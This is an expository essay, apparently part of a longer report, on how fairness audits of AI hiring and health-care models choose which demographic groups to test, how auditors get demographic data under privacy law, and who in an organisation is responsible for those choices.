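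Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A model accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

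Real gaps will seldom cancel out so exactly, but Kearns and colleagues found similar problems when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. Gender Shades had already found such problems in commercial face-analysis software.

### Too many groups to count

The obvious remedy is to test every combination. Suppose a team records two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands, whether a person is disabled, and three dialects. That makes

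2 × 6 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 groups.

A test set of 10,000 people leaves an average of about 35 people in each group. If the true error rate for a group is 10%, a sample of 35 measures it to within about ten percentage points. The team could not tell a group for which the tool almost never fails from one for which it fails a fifth of the time. Measuring each rate to within two points would take about 860 people per group, or nearly 250,000 in all. Adding one more yes-or-no characteristic would double the total.

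Real groups also vary in size. If 2% of applicants speak a particular dialect and 10% of those speakers are disabled, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 20 disabled speakers of that dialect, before the team divides them by sex, age or ethnicity.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 288 tests would flag about 14 groups even if the tool worked equally well for everyone. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction makes real gaps harder to detect. Merging small groups means fewer tests with more people in each, but it may hide the gap the team is looking for.

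### Letting a program search for the groups

A program can also search the data for badly served groups. In Kearns and colleagues' method, people choose the protected characteristics and how rules may combine them, as in "female, over 40 and disabled". An auditing program then searches for a rule that predicts the model's decisions from those characteristics alone. A rule that predicts them well enough identifies a group that the model accepts unusually often or rarely. A second program retrains the model with a penalty for the gap between that group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. The two programs alternate until the largest gap found is acceptably small.

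The auditing program needs only people's protected characteristics and the decisions about them, plus the true outcomes if the auditor wants to compare error rates. An outside auditor could therefore use it to check a commercial product.

The method limits each group's gap according to the group's size. For selection rates, the condition is

(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

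where γ is a limit that people set. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the résumé tool selected 30% of everyone but only 18.3% of those aged 40 or over, who made up 30% of the pool. Their score is 0.30 × 0.117 = 0.035. Now take a group that makes up 1% of applicants and suppose the tool never selects any of them. Their score is only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. With a limit of 0.01, the search would flag the age gap and pass the total exclusion of the smaller group.

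This weighting makes statistical sense because small samples give unreliable estimates. But it means a search does not solve the problem of the 288 groups. A search can find a large group that nobody thought to check, while people in very small groups remain about as poorly protected as before.

A program can't search every conceivable group either. Any imperfect model does terribly on the group made up of everyone it got wrong, and finding that group is uninformative. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the search to groups that fairly simple rules can describe. They prove that even then, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find the unfair group in every case. Ordinary machine-learning techniques often work well in practice, but when they find no unfair group, one may still exist.

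Making a model fairer by this definition can also make it less accurate. The researchers tried their method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They compared false alarm rates across groups of communities that the program could define with 18 characteristics, mostly racial statistics. A model that always predicted "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. Their models ranged from 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025 to 21% error with no measured unfairness. A score of 0.025 could mean, for example, a ten-point gap affecting a quarter of the communities. The experiment shows that the search is practical. But the researchers measured the results on the training data, so the models might do worse on new cases. They leave the choice between accuracy and fairness to "stakeholders or policymakers".

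### Predictions that are right for every group

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed a related method for models that predict probabilities. Such a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if a hospital's model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of falling ill, about 30% of them should fall ill.

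Calibration for one broad group can still hide unfairness. Suppose 100 older applicants apply for a job. Twenty of them each have an 80% chance of doing it well, and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. The average is 20%, so a tool that gives all 100 a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated for older applicants. The 20 strong candidates lose their chance of an interview because the tool does not distinguish them from the other 80.

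Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration within many overlapping groups at once, which they call multicalibration. For every group *S* in a chosen collection and every score *v*, it requires

|*v* − average true probability among members of *S* with score *v*| ≤ α,

where α is the largest error allowed. If a simple rule, such as "over 40 with a current licence", picks out the 20 strong candidates, the tool can no longer give them a score of 20%. The method looks for a group and a score where the predictions are wrong, corrects them, and repeats this until it finds no more. The groups must be reasonably large, but they need not involve protected characteristics.

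Unlike equalising error rates, multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, because its corrections bring predictions closer to the truth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test that lowered its risk predictions for Ashkenazi patients to equalise error rates would mislead them. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions within both populations.

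The main requirements are data and computing. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a small, fixed set of groups, the rate is again 1/ε².

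Checking someone else's model may be harder still. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far a given model falls short of multicalibration can take more computation than training a new model that achieves it. This could make it hard for an employer or regulator to check a product without rebuilding it.

Researchers have often searched far fewer groups than the theory allows. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), experiments with one leading method used at most three characteristics (race or ethnicity, gender and type of insurance), which produced between 14 and 28 combinations. The paper proposes checking every group in the data and declining to make a prediction where the evidence is inconsistent. That would widen the search, but somebody would have to decide what happens to people who get no prediction.

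### A search in everyday use

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has made this kind of search practical for routine use. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier methods had seen little use in industry partly because engineers had to define each group themselves, with questions such as "is an adult in the US?". Engineers often didn't know which groups to protect, and those groups could change with the law or company policy.

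Users of MCGrad name only the features that matter, such as age and country. The program builds decision trees that divide people by those features and by the model's existing predictions, then corrects the predictions wherever they are wrong. It repeats this with the corrected predictions until results on data it has set aside stop improving.

Meta uses the program in hundreds of models. In live trials, it significantly outperformed a simpler standard correction on 24 of 27 models. On another of the company's systems, it improved overall calibration for 86% of more than 120 models. These results are good evidence that searching for badly served groups is practical for a large company. But they measure overall performance, which may be all some engineers wanted to improve, so they don't show that any disadvantaged group received better treatment.

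MCGrad also leaves much of the choice to people. An engineer who names only age and country won't learn that the model fails disabled users, and naming disability would not help if the company had no record of who was disabled. If the search finds that the résumé tool does badly with men under 30 from two particular towns, someone has to find out whether that reflects prejudice, a closed training college or bad luck, because the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it is unfair.

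### A model that predicted the wrong thing

All these methods compare a model's predictions with a recorded outcome, so they inherit any unfairness in that outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data. The problem can be serious, as it was with the American software that selected patients for extra care.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined that software in *Science* in 2019, and Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) summarise the findings in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But providers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Using a closer measure of need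 would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Race would have been on almost any list of groups to check, but naming it was not enough. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs, separately for Black and white patients, could have found the predictions accurate for both. If two patients are equally ill but one receives $8,000 of care a year and the other $5,000, a model that predicts those amounts makes no error, and neither Kearns and colleagues' comparison of error rates nor multicalibration would detect a problem. An auditor would see the unfairness only by comparing the scores with the patients' health.

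The mistake was choosing to predict cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and propose that every important audit identify who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why any stand-in for the real goal is a good one. A team that answered these questions about the health-care software would at least have had to explain why spending was a good guide to illness. Their explanation might still have sounded reasonable, because cost data is easy to obtain and sick people do tend to cost more. Asking about the stand-in works best when the people answering include someone who knows which patients go without care.

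The résumé tool's equivalent of cost is past managers' ratings. The tool could predict those ratings accurately for all 288 groups and still not help older applicants.

### Hiring tools that had passed their checks

Pymetrics, the vendor whose game-based hiring models Bommasani and colleagues studied, also had race on its list. The company tried to remove bias from each model. Its researchers had compared selection rates across many demographic groups and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and supported its claim that it had constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

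The overall figures were acceptable but hid adverse impact on both Asian and Black applicants. Over the whole dataset, the models recommended 53.3% of applications from Asian people, 0.91 times the rate for White people. But 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact on Asian applicants, even after correction for the number of tests, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful racial group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

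The company's analysis did not include the job as a category. Even sorting positions by occupation did not help much, since only architecture and engineering then had ratios below 0.8 for Black and Asian applicants.

A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, says the average hides "the real discrimination happening job by job". This claim is stronger than the paper's evidence, which included no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work.

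### People with no label in common

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a harm that no list of demographic groups would reveal. When many employers buy models from one vendor, they may all reject the same person. Among people who applied for ten positions through the vendor pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if every decision were independent. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often ten different applicants, chosen at random, would all fail if each applied for one of the positions. The actual rate of total rejection was higher than the calculated rate, whatever the number of applications. They repeated the comparison with data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that mostly did not share a vendor. In that data, the rate of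 total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce.

The rejected applicants were probably suited to some jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But in a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only for jobs connected with those they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

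These people may have nothing in common except the way they play a set of computer games. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some will share no legally protected characteristic. A team could not have named them as a group before the models existed, because the models created the group.

It is less clear whether this is unfair. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of people without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left over whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. This assumes that employers fill all their vacancies from the candidates who remain. The argument is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment, but it does little to address who is left over. If the same ten people lose in every round, they bear a harm that independent decisions would have spread among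 many more people. The paper accepts that this would be especially worrying if those ten were disproportionately of one race or gender.

### Which groups researchers check

Health research offers some evidence of which groups people list. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI published between 2020 and 2024 and recorded which characteristics each study used to divide patients into groups.

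| Characteristic | Studies that used it (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 |
| Age | 26 |
| Income, education, insurance or similar | 14 |
| Illness or treatment | 10 |
| Scanner or hospital | 4 |
| Disability | 0 |

Sixty-six studies used at least one demographic characteristic. One compared left-handed and right-handed patients. None compared disabled patients with others, although many laws protect disabled people. Mahamadou and colleagues suspect that researchers use whatever labels their data already contains.

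The review searched one database for papers containing the phrase "bias mitigation", a search that may favour researchers who think of fairness in terms of demographic groups. Researchers who study whether a model works on different scanners may call the same concern reliability. The figures therefore probably understate how often medical researchers check clinical differences, but the choice of search phrase is a less convincing explanation for the absence of disability.

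Mahamadou and colleagues then asked people about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. They held 20 individual interviews with patients, clinicians, developers and others, and two focus groups of four patients each. One question was whether any group was more likely to be harmed. The answers produced 11 groups, most of which a standard list would omit.

One tool predicted when a repeat blood test would be unnecessary. A clinician worried about patients on blood thinners, who may need several more days of tests after a bleed even if their results look stable. Another tool screened electrocardiograms for a rare heart condition. A developer warned that a pattern that would suggest disease in someone of northern European ancestry could be normal in a young Black athlete. Race and age together would not have identified this group, because athletic training also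 mattered.

The third tool predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, so that staff could offer them support. Patients and a clinician raised the problem of limited English. Someone who can't read the instructions on a bottle may take the medicine incorrectly and return to hospital for a reason missing from the model's clinical data. None of the 73 studies had compared patients by how well they knew English.

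These interviews identified possible harms but did not test whether the tools treated the 11 groups worse. Some of the worries may prove unfounded, and all came from one hospital system. Other research shows that such differences can be real. Mahamadou and colleagues cite Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2025), who evaluated a breast cancer screening system that American regulators had cleared. It performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some types of image and tumour, so an audit limited to demographic groups would have missed these weaknesses.

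Asking people can reveal problems such as a patient's language barrier that no database records, while searching data can reveal a combination of characteristics that nobody would think to mention. Neither method replaces a short standard list, which would have prompted at least some of the 73 research teams to consider disability. No study here compared the three approaches on the same system, so it is unknown how many harms each would find or miss.

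### Models with open-ended uses

A hospital tool or a résumé ranker has a known purpose, but a general-purpose language model might be used to write a reference, summarise medical notes or advise a tenant, and the people at risk differ each time. To test 288 groups in 20 uses and ten languages, a developer would have to check 57,600 combinations, and customers would soon find uses it hadn't tested.

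Automated search is also harder to apply. The methods of Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. need a definite prediction or decision, and usually a record of the right answer. A conversation about how to ask for a pay rise has neither, and the developer may not know the user's age or ethnicity.

Researchers therefore tend to fix one task and vary one or two characteristics, as Gao and colleagues did with applicants' names. Such tests are precise, but people also reveal who they are in other ways, such as through dialect. Bommasani and colleagues cite *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). A model could treat every name alike and still fail a test that varied the applicant's dialect.

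Developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. A bias score in the card applies only to the groups, tasks and languages tested. A good average can hide a gap in one use, just as pymetrics' overall figures hid gaps in particular jobs. Customers should therefore check what a score covers before relying on it, and treat bias in any untested use as unknown.

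Bommasani and colleagues warn that repeated rejection may also occur when hiring tools from different companies rely on the same underlying model. If one vendor's tool rejects an applicant, its competitors' tools might reject them too, even though each vendor has tested its own product.

Naming groups becomes easier once someone puts a general-purpose model to a particular use. An employer that uses one to summarise résumés can test whether the summaries omit older qualifications or misstate foreign ones. It can ask recruiters and applicants what else might go wrong, and keep checking after the system is in use. A software engineer who worked on image classification told Holstein and colleagues in 2019 that a team would learn about unfairness after release "if someone raises hell online". Mahamadou and colleagues quote the remark as a sign of developers' uncertainty. An employer could find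 out sooner by giving applicants an easy way to report strange results, and could then add each newly discovered group to its next tests.

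## Whether the necessary demographic data can be had

An employer that adds a group to its fairness tests needs to know which applicants belong to that group. Résumés seldom mention ethnicity, disability or religion, and the developer of the résumé-ranking tool may never see its customers' records. The tool can therefore go untested for bias against a group that everyone agreed to include.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about obtaining demographic data. Almost every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender. Few had data on race outside employment, health care and some financial services, so most did not test for racial bias. A product manager in social media said that colleagues asked "Where's race?" in response to every assessment.

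These practitioners faced a conflict between privacy and measurement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) discourages organisations from collecting more data than they need, and gives extra protection to "special category" data such as ethnicity, religion and health. A fairness test may need that data, but nobody can promise beforehand that the test will find anything. Many legal teams were cautious, and some also feared that a company that found discrimination without knowing how to fix it would have created evidence for a lawsuit.

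Since then, the EU has explicitly permitted organisations to use such data to look for bias, and LinkedIn has begun to measure racial gaps without storing estimates of each member's race. But data is still scarce. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for working with incomplete records, finds that users still lack adequate tools. In the United States, the EEOC has proposed ending companies' annual counts of workers by race and sex, which would make data even scarcer.

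### Asking people, or paying them

The simplest way to get demographic data is to ask people for it. LinkedIn invites its American members to state their race, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% have done so. Those who answer differ measurably from those who don't, so the company can't treat them as representative of the rest. When one social media platform asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, they said no and wondered what it would stop showing them if they did. Voluntary questions probably miss many of the people who have most reason to distrust the organisation asking.

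The answers can also be hard to use. A product manager in hiring told Andrus and colleagues that the official categories offered six boxes for race and two for gender, which did not work for many people. More boxes would let more people describe themselves accurately, but would leave fewer people in each box.

A company can instead pay a panel of volunteers who agree to state their demographic groups. Some of the companies in the interviews obtained racial data this way, after strict legal review. A panel works well for testing whether speech software understands a dialect, and the organisers can seek out people from small groups. It is less useful for hiring, because the volunteers' scores don't show which real applicants lost interviews. Volunteers may also write better résumés than other applicants, and the panel misses anyone who lacks the time to take part or doesn't want to be identified.

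### Inferring the group

When organisations can't ask, they sometimes infer. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard American method, estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has that surname, then adjusts for where each group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and a White person is three times as likely as a Black person to live in a certain suburb. Weighting each share by that likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 for Black and 0.4 × 3 for White, so someone with that surname in that suburb has an estimated 33% chance of being Black. An analyst who assigns everyone their most likely race will label that person White.

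*STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of inferring race, cites research that found Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) often mislabels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods. It gives BISG's overall error rate among Florida voters as 15.1%. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that BISG also often mislabels women who took the surname of a husband of another race. The resulting bias is the product of how common such surnames are, how much they reduce the chance of a correct label, and how far these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

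Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each, and 20% of each group are labelled as the other group. If the labelling errors are unrelated to selection, the measured rates will be 38% and 32%, so the gap will appear to be 6 percentage points instead of 10.

| Label | Who has it | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
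| A | 800 from A, 200 from B | 320 + 60 = 380 | 38% |
| B | 800 from B, 200 from A | 240 + 80 = 320 | 32% |

The true gap of ten percentage points appears as six. For two groups of equal size with the same share *e* of wrong labels,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*).

When people's demographic labels are wrong, the effect on the measured gap between groups depends on whether the mislabelled people are typical of their group. If they are mostly the better-off members of a minority, those who remain will look worse off than the group really is, and the measured gap may grow. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in loan approvals by up to 43%.

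*ℓBISG* (2026) sets out mathematically how assigning each person to their most likely group biases the result. LinkedIn instead counts each member partly in every group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. This gives the right answer only if people with the same surname and address have the same outcomes whatever their race. In the example above, where selection depends on the true group, counting each person as 80% one group and 20% the other would shrink the gap further, to 3.6 points. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that measured gaps shrink towards zero when surnames and addresses reveal little about many members' race.

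Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that names can help measure discrimination against women in résumé screening, because a recruiter also infers gender from the name. But this method misgenders some transgender people and is likely to miss discrimination against nonbinary people. Dong and Wang would use it only where it brings benefits that no other reasonable method could. For some characteristics, even a rough guess may be unavailable or unacceptable. A manager in finance told Andrus and colleagues that regulators did not enforce the ban on discrimination based on sexuality because they knew lenders could not easily get the data.

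### Keeping the data out of the company's hands

People may be more willing to share their demographic data if the company never sees it. An outside body can hold the group labels, match them with the company's results, and return only totals. Airbnb and Meta have used outside facilitators to help measure disparities on their platforms. This protects privacy but does not correct wrong labels, and it leaves out anyone the outside body has no record of. Andrus and colleagues warn that the outside body also becomes responsible for deciding which groups matter, and may not do so.

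LinkedIn keeps the race estimates with its responsible AI team and the results of the system under test with a product team. Both teams encrypt their data before exchanging it. They can match members without reading each other's lists, and the responsible AI team can add up the encrypted results, weighted by the race estimates, without decrypting them. The teams decrypt only the totals for each group, then delete the members' records. To protect people who stated their race, the software also randomly changes about 5% of their answers before each measurement.

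The encryption adds hardly any error. In a test on synthetic data, the results were within 0.0003 of the known values. The main errors come from inferring race and from leaving people out. BISG relies on the US census, so LinkedIn excludes members abroad. It also excludes residents of some US states because of local privacy laws.

Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant disparity in either of two ranking systems. This is only modest evidence of fairness, partly because inferring demographic data can shrink the measured gaps. One of the tests also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members, so it could have missed a disparity affecting only one of those groups. LinkedIn reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals, or ranges of plausible values, do not overlap, and this rule can miss statistically significant differences. Few small developers could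 copy the system, since testing its software cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by one party.

### What EU law allows

Age and sex are not special category data, so the developer of the résumé tool can compare older and younger applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The developer needs an additional legal basis to use data on ethnicity, religion or health. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides one in a new Article 4a of the AI Act.

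The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The amended Act extends it to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only exceptionally, as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

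1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
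6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The permission already applies, although the Act's duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027. It doesn't require deployers, or developers of systems outside the high-risk class, to look for bias, so an employer that doesn't want to know whether its tool is biased can still decline to collect the data.

The ban on access by other parties seems to conflict with using an outside body. Read literally, it would stop an employer relying on Article 4a from sending applicants' ethnicity to the tool's developer or an independent auditor. LinkedIn's separation of two teams within one company would fit the rule more easily. Deleting the data protects applicants, but the employer may have to collect it again to check whether a gap has returned. By contrast, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights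 group EDRi, objects that the amendment "weakens or complicates" safeguards on sensitive data.

Even where the law permits the use of demographic data, someone still has to choose the categories. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to the EU, where the ethnic distinctions that matter vary by country. Dong and Wang note that France does not collect racial statistics.

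### An audit with missing records

*Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, had data on real candidates, but not all the data it needed. It examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, across seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. A commercial platform, TalentClue, searches the candidates and returns matching profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides.

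Besides the gaps in shortlisting women for mid-salary and full-time jobs, the minimum salaries of vacancies matched to women were on average €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. They shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, but only 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. The overall gap between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. But shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, so the narrower gap may not mean that the process became fairer.

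The data contained no qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified candidates. TalentClue lets analysts filter people by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did so, and it did not know whom the platform had left out of the search results. The audit therefore could not determine whether the gaps came from the mix of candidates, the platform or the analysts. The agency also did not systematically collect employers' decisions, which makes the similar hiring figures for men and women less reassuring.

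People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Non-binary people had only 285 entries. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of them, compared with 11.9% of men, and sent none to employers. The shortlisting gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the absence of referrals is weak evidence, because even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, 285 entries would produce only one or two referrals.

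According to the audit, 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. If the people with missing details fared differently from the rest, the measured gaps could be too large or too small. The figures are also hard to reconcile. With 24% missing, about 378,000 of the 497,000 entries would have a known gender, yet the audit lists more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, which is over 480,000 in total.

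### Groups that may not want a record

Some people don't want their demographic data recorded, because others could use it against them. In November 2025 the EEOC asked a court to make the University of Pennsylvania hand over information about Jewish employees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*. The agency was investigating antisemitism, so the list was meant to help the people on it. But one objector said in a statement that history had taught people "to be vigilant when governments compile lists of people based on religious identity", according to WHYY's *Federal judge orders Penn to turn over information on Jewish staffers*.

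In March 2026 a judge ordered the university to provide most of the information, but not each employee's links to particular Jewish organisations (Bloomberg Government, *UPenn Told by Judge to Send Jewish Staff Names in EEOC Probe*, 2026). The university appealed, and the EEOC later dropped its demand (Pierre, *Trump Administration Drops Requests for Private Data*). The case did not involve AI, but an agency could make a similar demand for data that an employer had collected to test its software.

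The argument for collecting demographic data is that harm to a group is hard to show when nobody records who belongs to it. One health-care organisation in Andrus and colleagues' study found that its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. They could not have done this if the organisation had considered language too sensitive to record.

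The danger comes mainly from a lasting list of names, which an organisation does not always need. It can delete individual records after calculating the totals, as LinkedIn does, or test a hiring tool with invented applicants. For example, it could submit two identical résumés, adding volunteering at a synagogue to one. This would show whether the tool penalised that detail, but not whether it disadvantaged Jewish applicants in other ways. A group at risk of persecution may reasonably prefer this incomplete evidence to a register, and its members are better placed than an employer to make that choice. The case for keeping records is weakest when nobody intends to act on the results. Critics of collecting racial data on COVID-19 feared that, without a commitment to act, the figures would be used mainly to blame disadvantaged communities for their poor health.

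Of the views on who should choose the groups, the legal one depends most on demographic data. A claimant in a disparate impact case must show a gap between groups of real people, and New York's auditors need to know applicants' sex and race. A product team can start with a failure it has noticed, although it may favour groups for which it already has data. The people affected can describe harms that appear in no database, and a developer who ignores groups can test a system with invented applicants. But the law can also require organisations to collect the data and punish them for misusing it. American law has used that power unevenly. When Andrus and colleagues did their interviews, American law required mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but almost completely barred lenders from collecting it for other kinds of credit.

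## Who is responsible once the choice leaves the practitioner

A company list, a customer's demand or a statute can take the choice of which groups to check away from the people who build a product. Those people still write the code and run the tests, and some may be glad not to make that choice. Madaio and colleagues suggest that product teams that asked their companies for guidance on it may have wanted the company to "relieve them of the responsibility" of setting priorities.

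The researchers infer this from how uncertain the teams seemed when discussing which groups to prioritize. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the teams had no established way to consult experts or the people at risk. The participant who asked most directly for a company-wide list still expected each team to rank the groups on it, so practitioners can want help with a decision without wanting to avoid making it. "Responsibility" can also mean several things, so it is unclear what a list would relieve anyone of.

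### Three meanings of responsibility

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish several senses in which someone can be responsible for an event, such as having caused it or having had duties in a particular role. Three meanings matter most for the choice of groups:

- having the task, which means that making the choice or carrying it out is part of someone's job;
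- having to answer for it, which means that someone must explain the choice to people entitled to question it;
- bearing blame or liability, which means that someone suffers the consequences if the choice was wrong, such as criticism, dismissal or an order to pay damages.

Suppose the company that developed the résumé-ranking tool never compared older and younger applicants. A data scientist had the job of running the fairness tests, and a product manager has to explain to the company's reviewers why the tests left out age. If a rejected 55-year-old sues, the employer or the developer may have to pay, but probably not the data scientist or the manager. A start-up's founder may have all of these responsibilities, but in a large company they usually fall to different people. A policy that makes "all staff" responsible for fairness leaves it unclear which kind of responsibility each person has.

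### What moves with the choice

When a central team picks the groups, it should be accountable for its list. Engineers still have to apply the list. Nothing changes for a rejected applicant, because the same company is still liable.

When a customer makes the choice, less responsibility may shift to the customer than the developer supposes. For the fraud-detection team in the 2022 workshops, the customer defined good performance, but the team still had to build the model. People whose transfers the system wrongly blocked could complain to the transfer platform if they knew that software was involved, but they could hardly question the developer, whose name they had probably never heard.

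An employer that buys a résumé tool hands the task of ranking applicants to a supplier, but it generally keeps its liability under discrimination law. In New York City, an outside auditor only calculates the impact ratios. The employer must still publish them, and the audit law doesn't require anyone to act on them.

A legislature that lists protected characteristics answers to voters for the whole list, but no legislator will explain why a particular tool wasn't tested for bias against speakers of a dialect. The developer can reply that the law didn't require such a test.

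### Where practitioners place responsibility

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, public bodies and universities. The researchers left "ethics" undefined to find out what practitioners meant by it. All 21 practitioners considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they spread the responsibility for it among legislators, employers and clients and, once a product was in use, its users and even the machine.

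One participant said that an organisation always focused on "am I going to break the law?" and that ethics was "nice to think about". Another thought regulation let chief executives take a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders. Others trusted their employer's values, including one who called the company "highly, highly ethical" but could not remember what the letters of its motto stood for. A private-sector participant would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but said that otherwise "it's up to the client".

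The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves because their clients rarely understood the technology. One said that someone was always "telling you what to do, not how to do it", which leaves much to the practitioner. One participant had only an afternoon for a job that could have filled a week. Another admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences and expectations".

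Work on AI also passes through many organisations. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, researchers and managers on four continents. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always saw addressing it as the job of somebody outside their own team. Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one part without understanding the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it can also lead engineers to think that they needn't be concerned with anything beyond their own part.

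Participants at every stage could assign responsibility to someone else. One whose work had many possible uses compared it to building pipe-making machinery that a buyer then used to make gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demo from existing components did not take full responsibility for those components. He did not expect complaints about biased output, and he placed the final responsibility with the client who would deploy a translation service. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was much closer to the users, but he was glad that program managers dealt with customers because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

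Job descriptions had a similar effect. One participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it. At another company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A researcher there who talked to customers saw some value in filling them in himself, but said "it was not my role".

Neither study measured whether products were worse as a result. Both samples were small, and all but one of Widder and Nafus's participants were men. Still, two teams in different countries heard much the same thing, so the pattern is probably not limited to a few companies.

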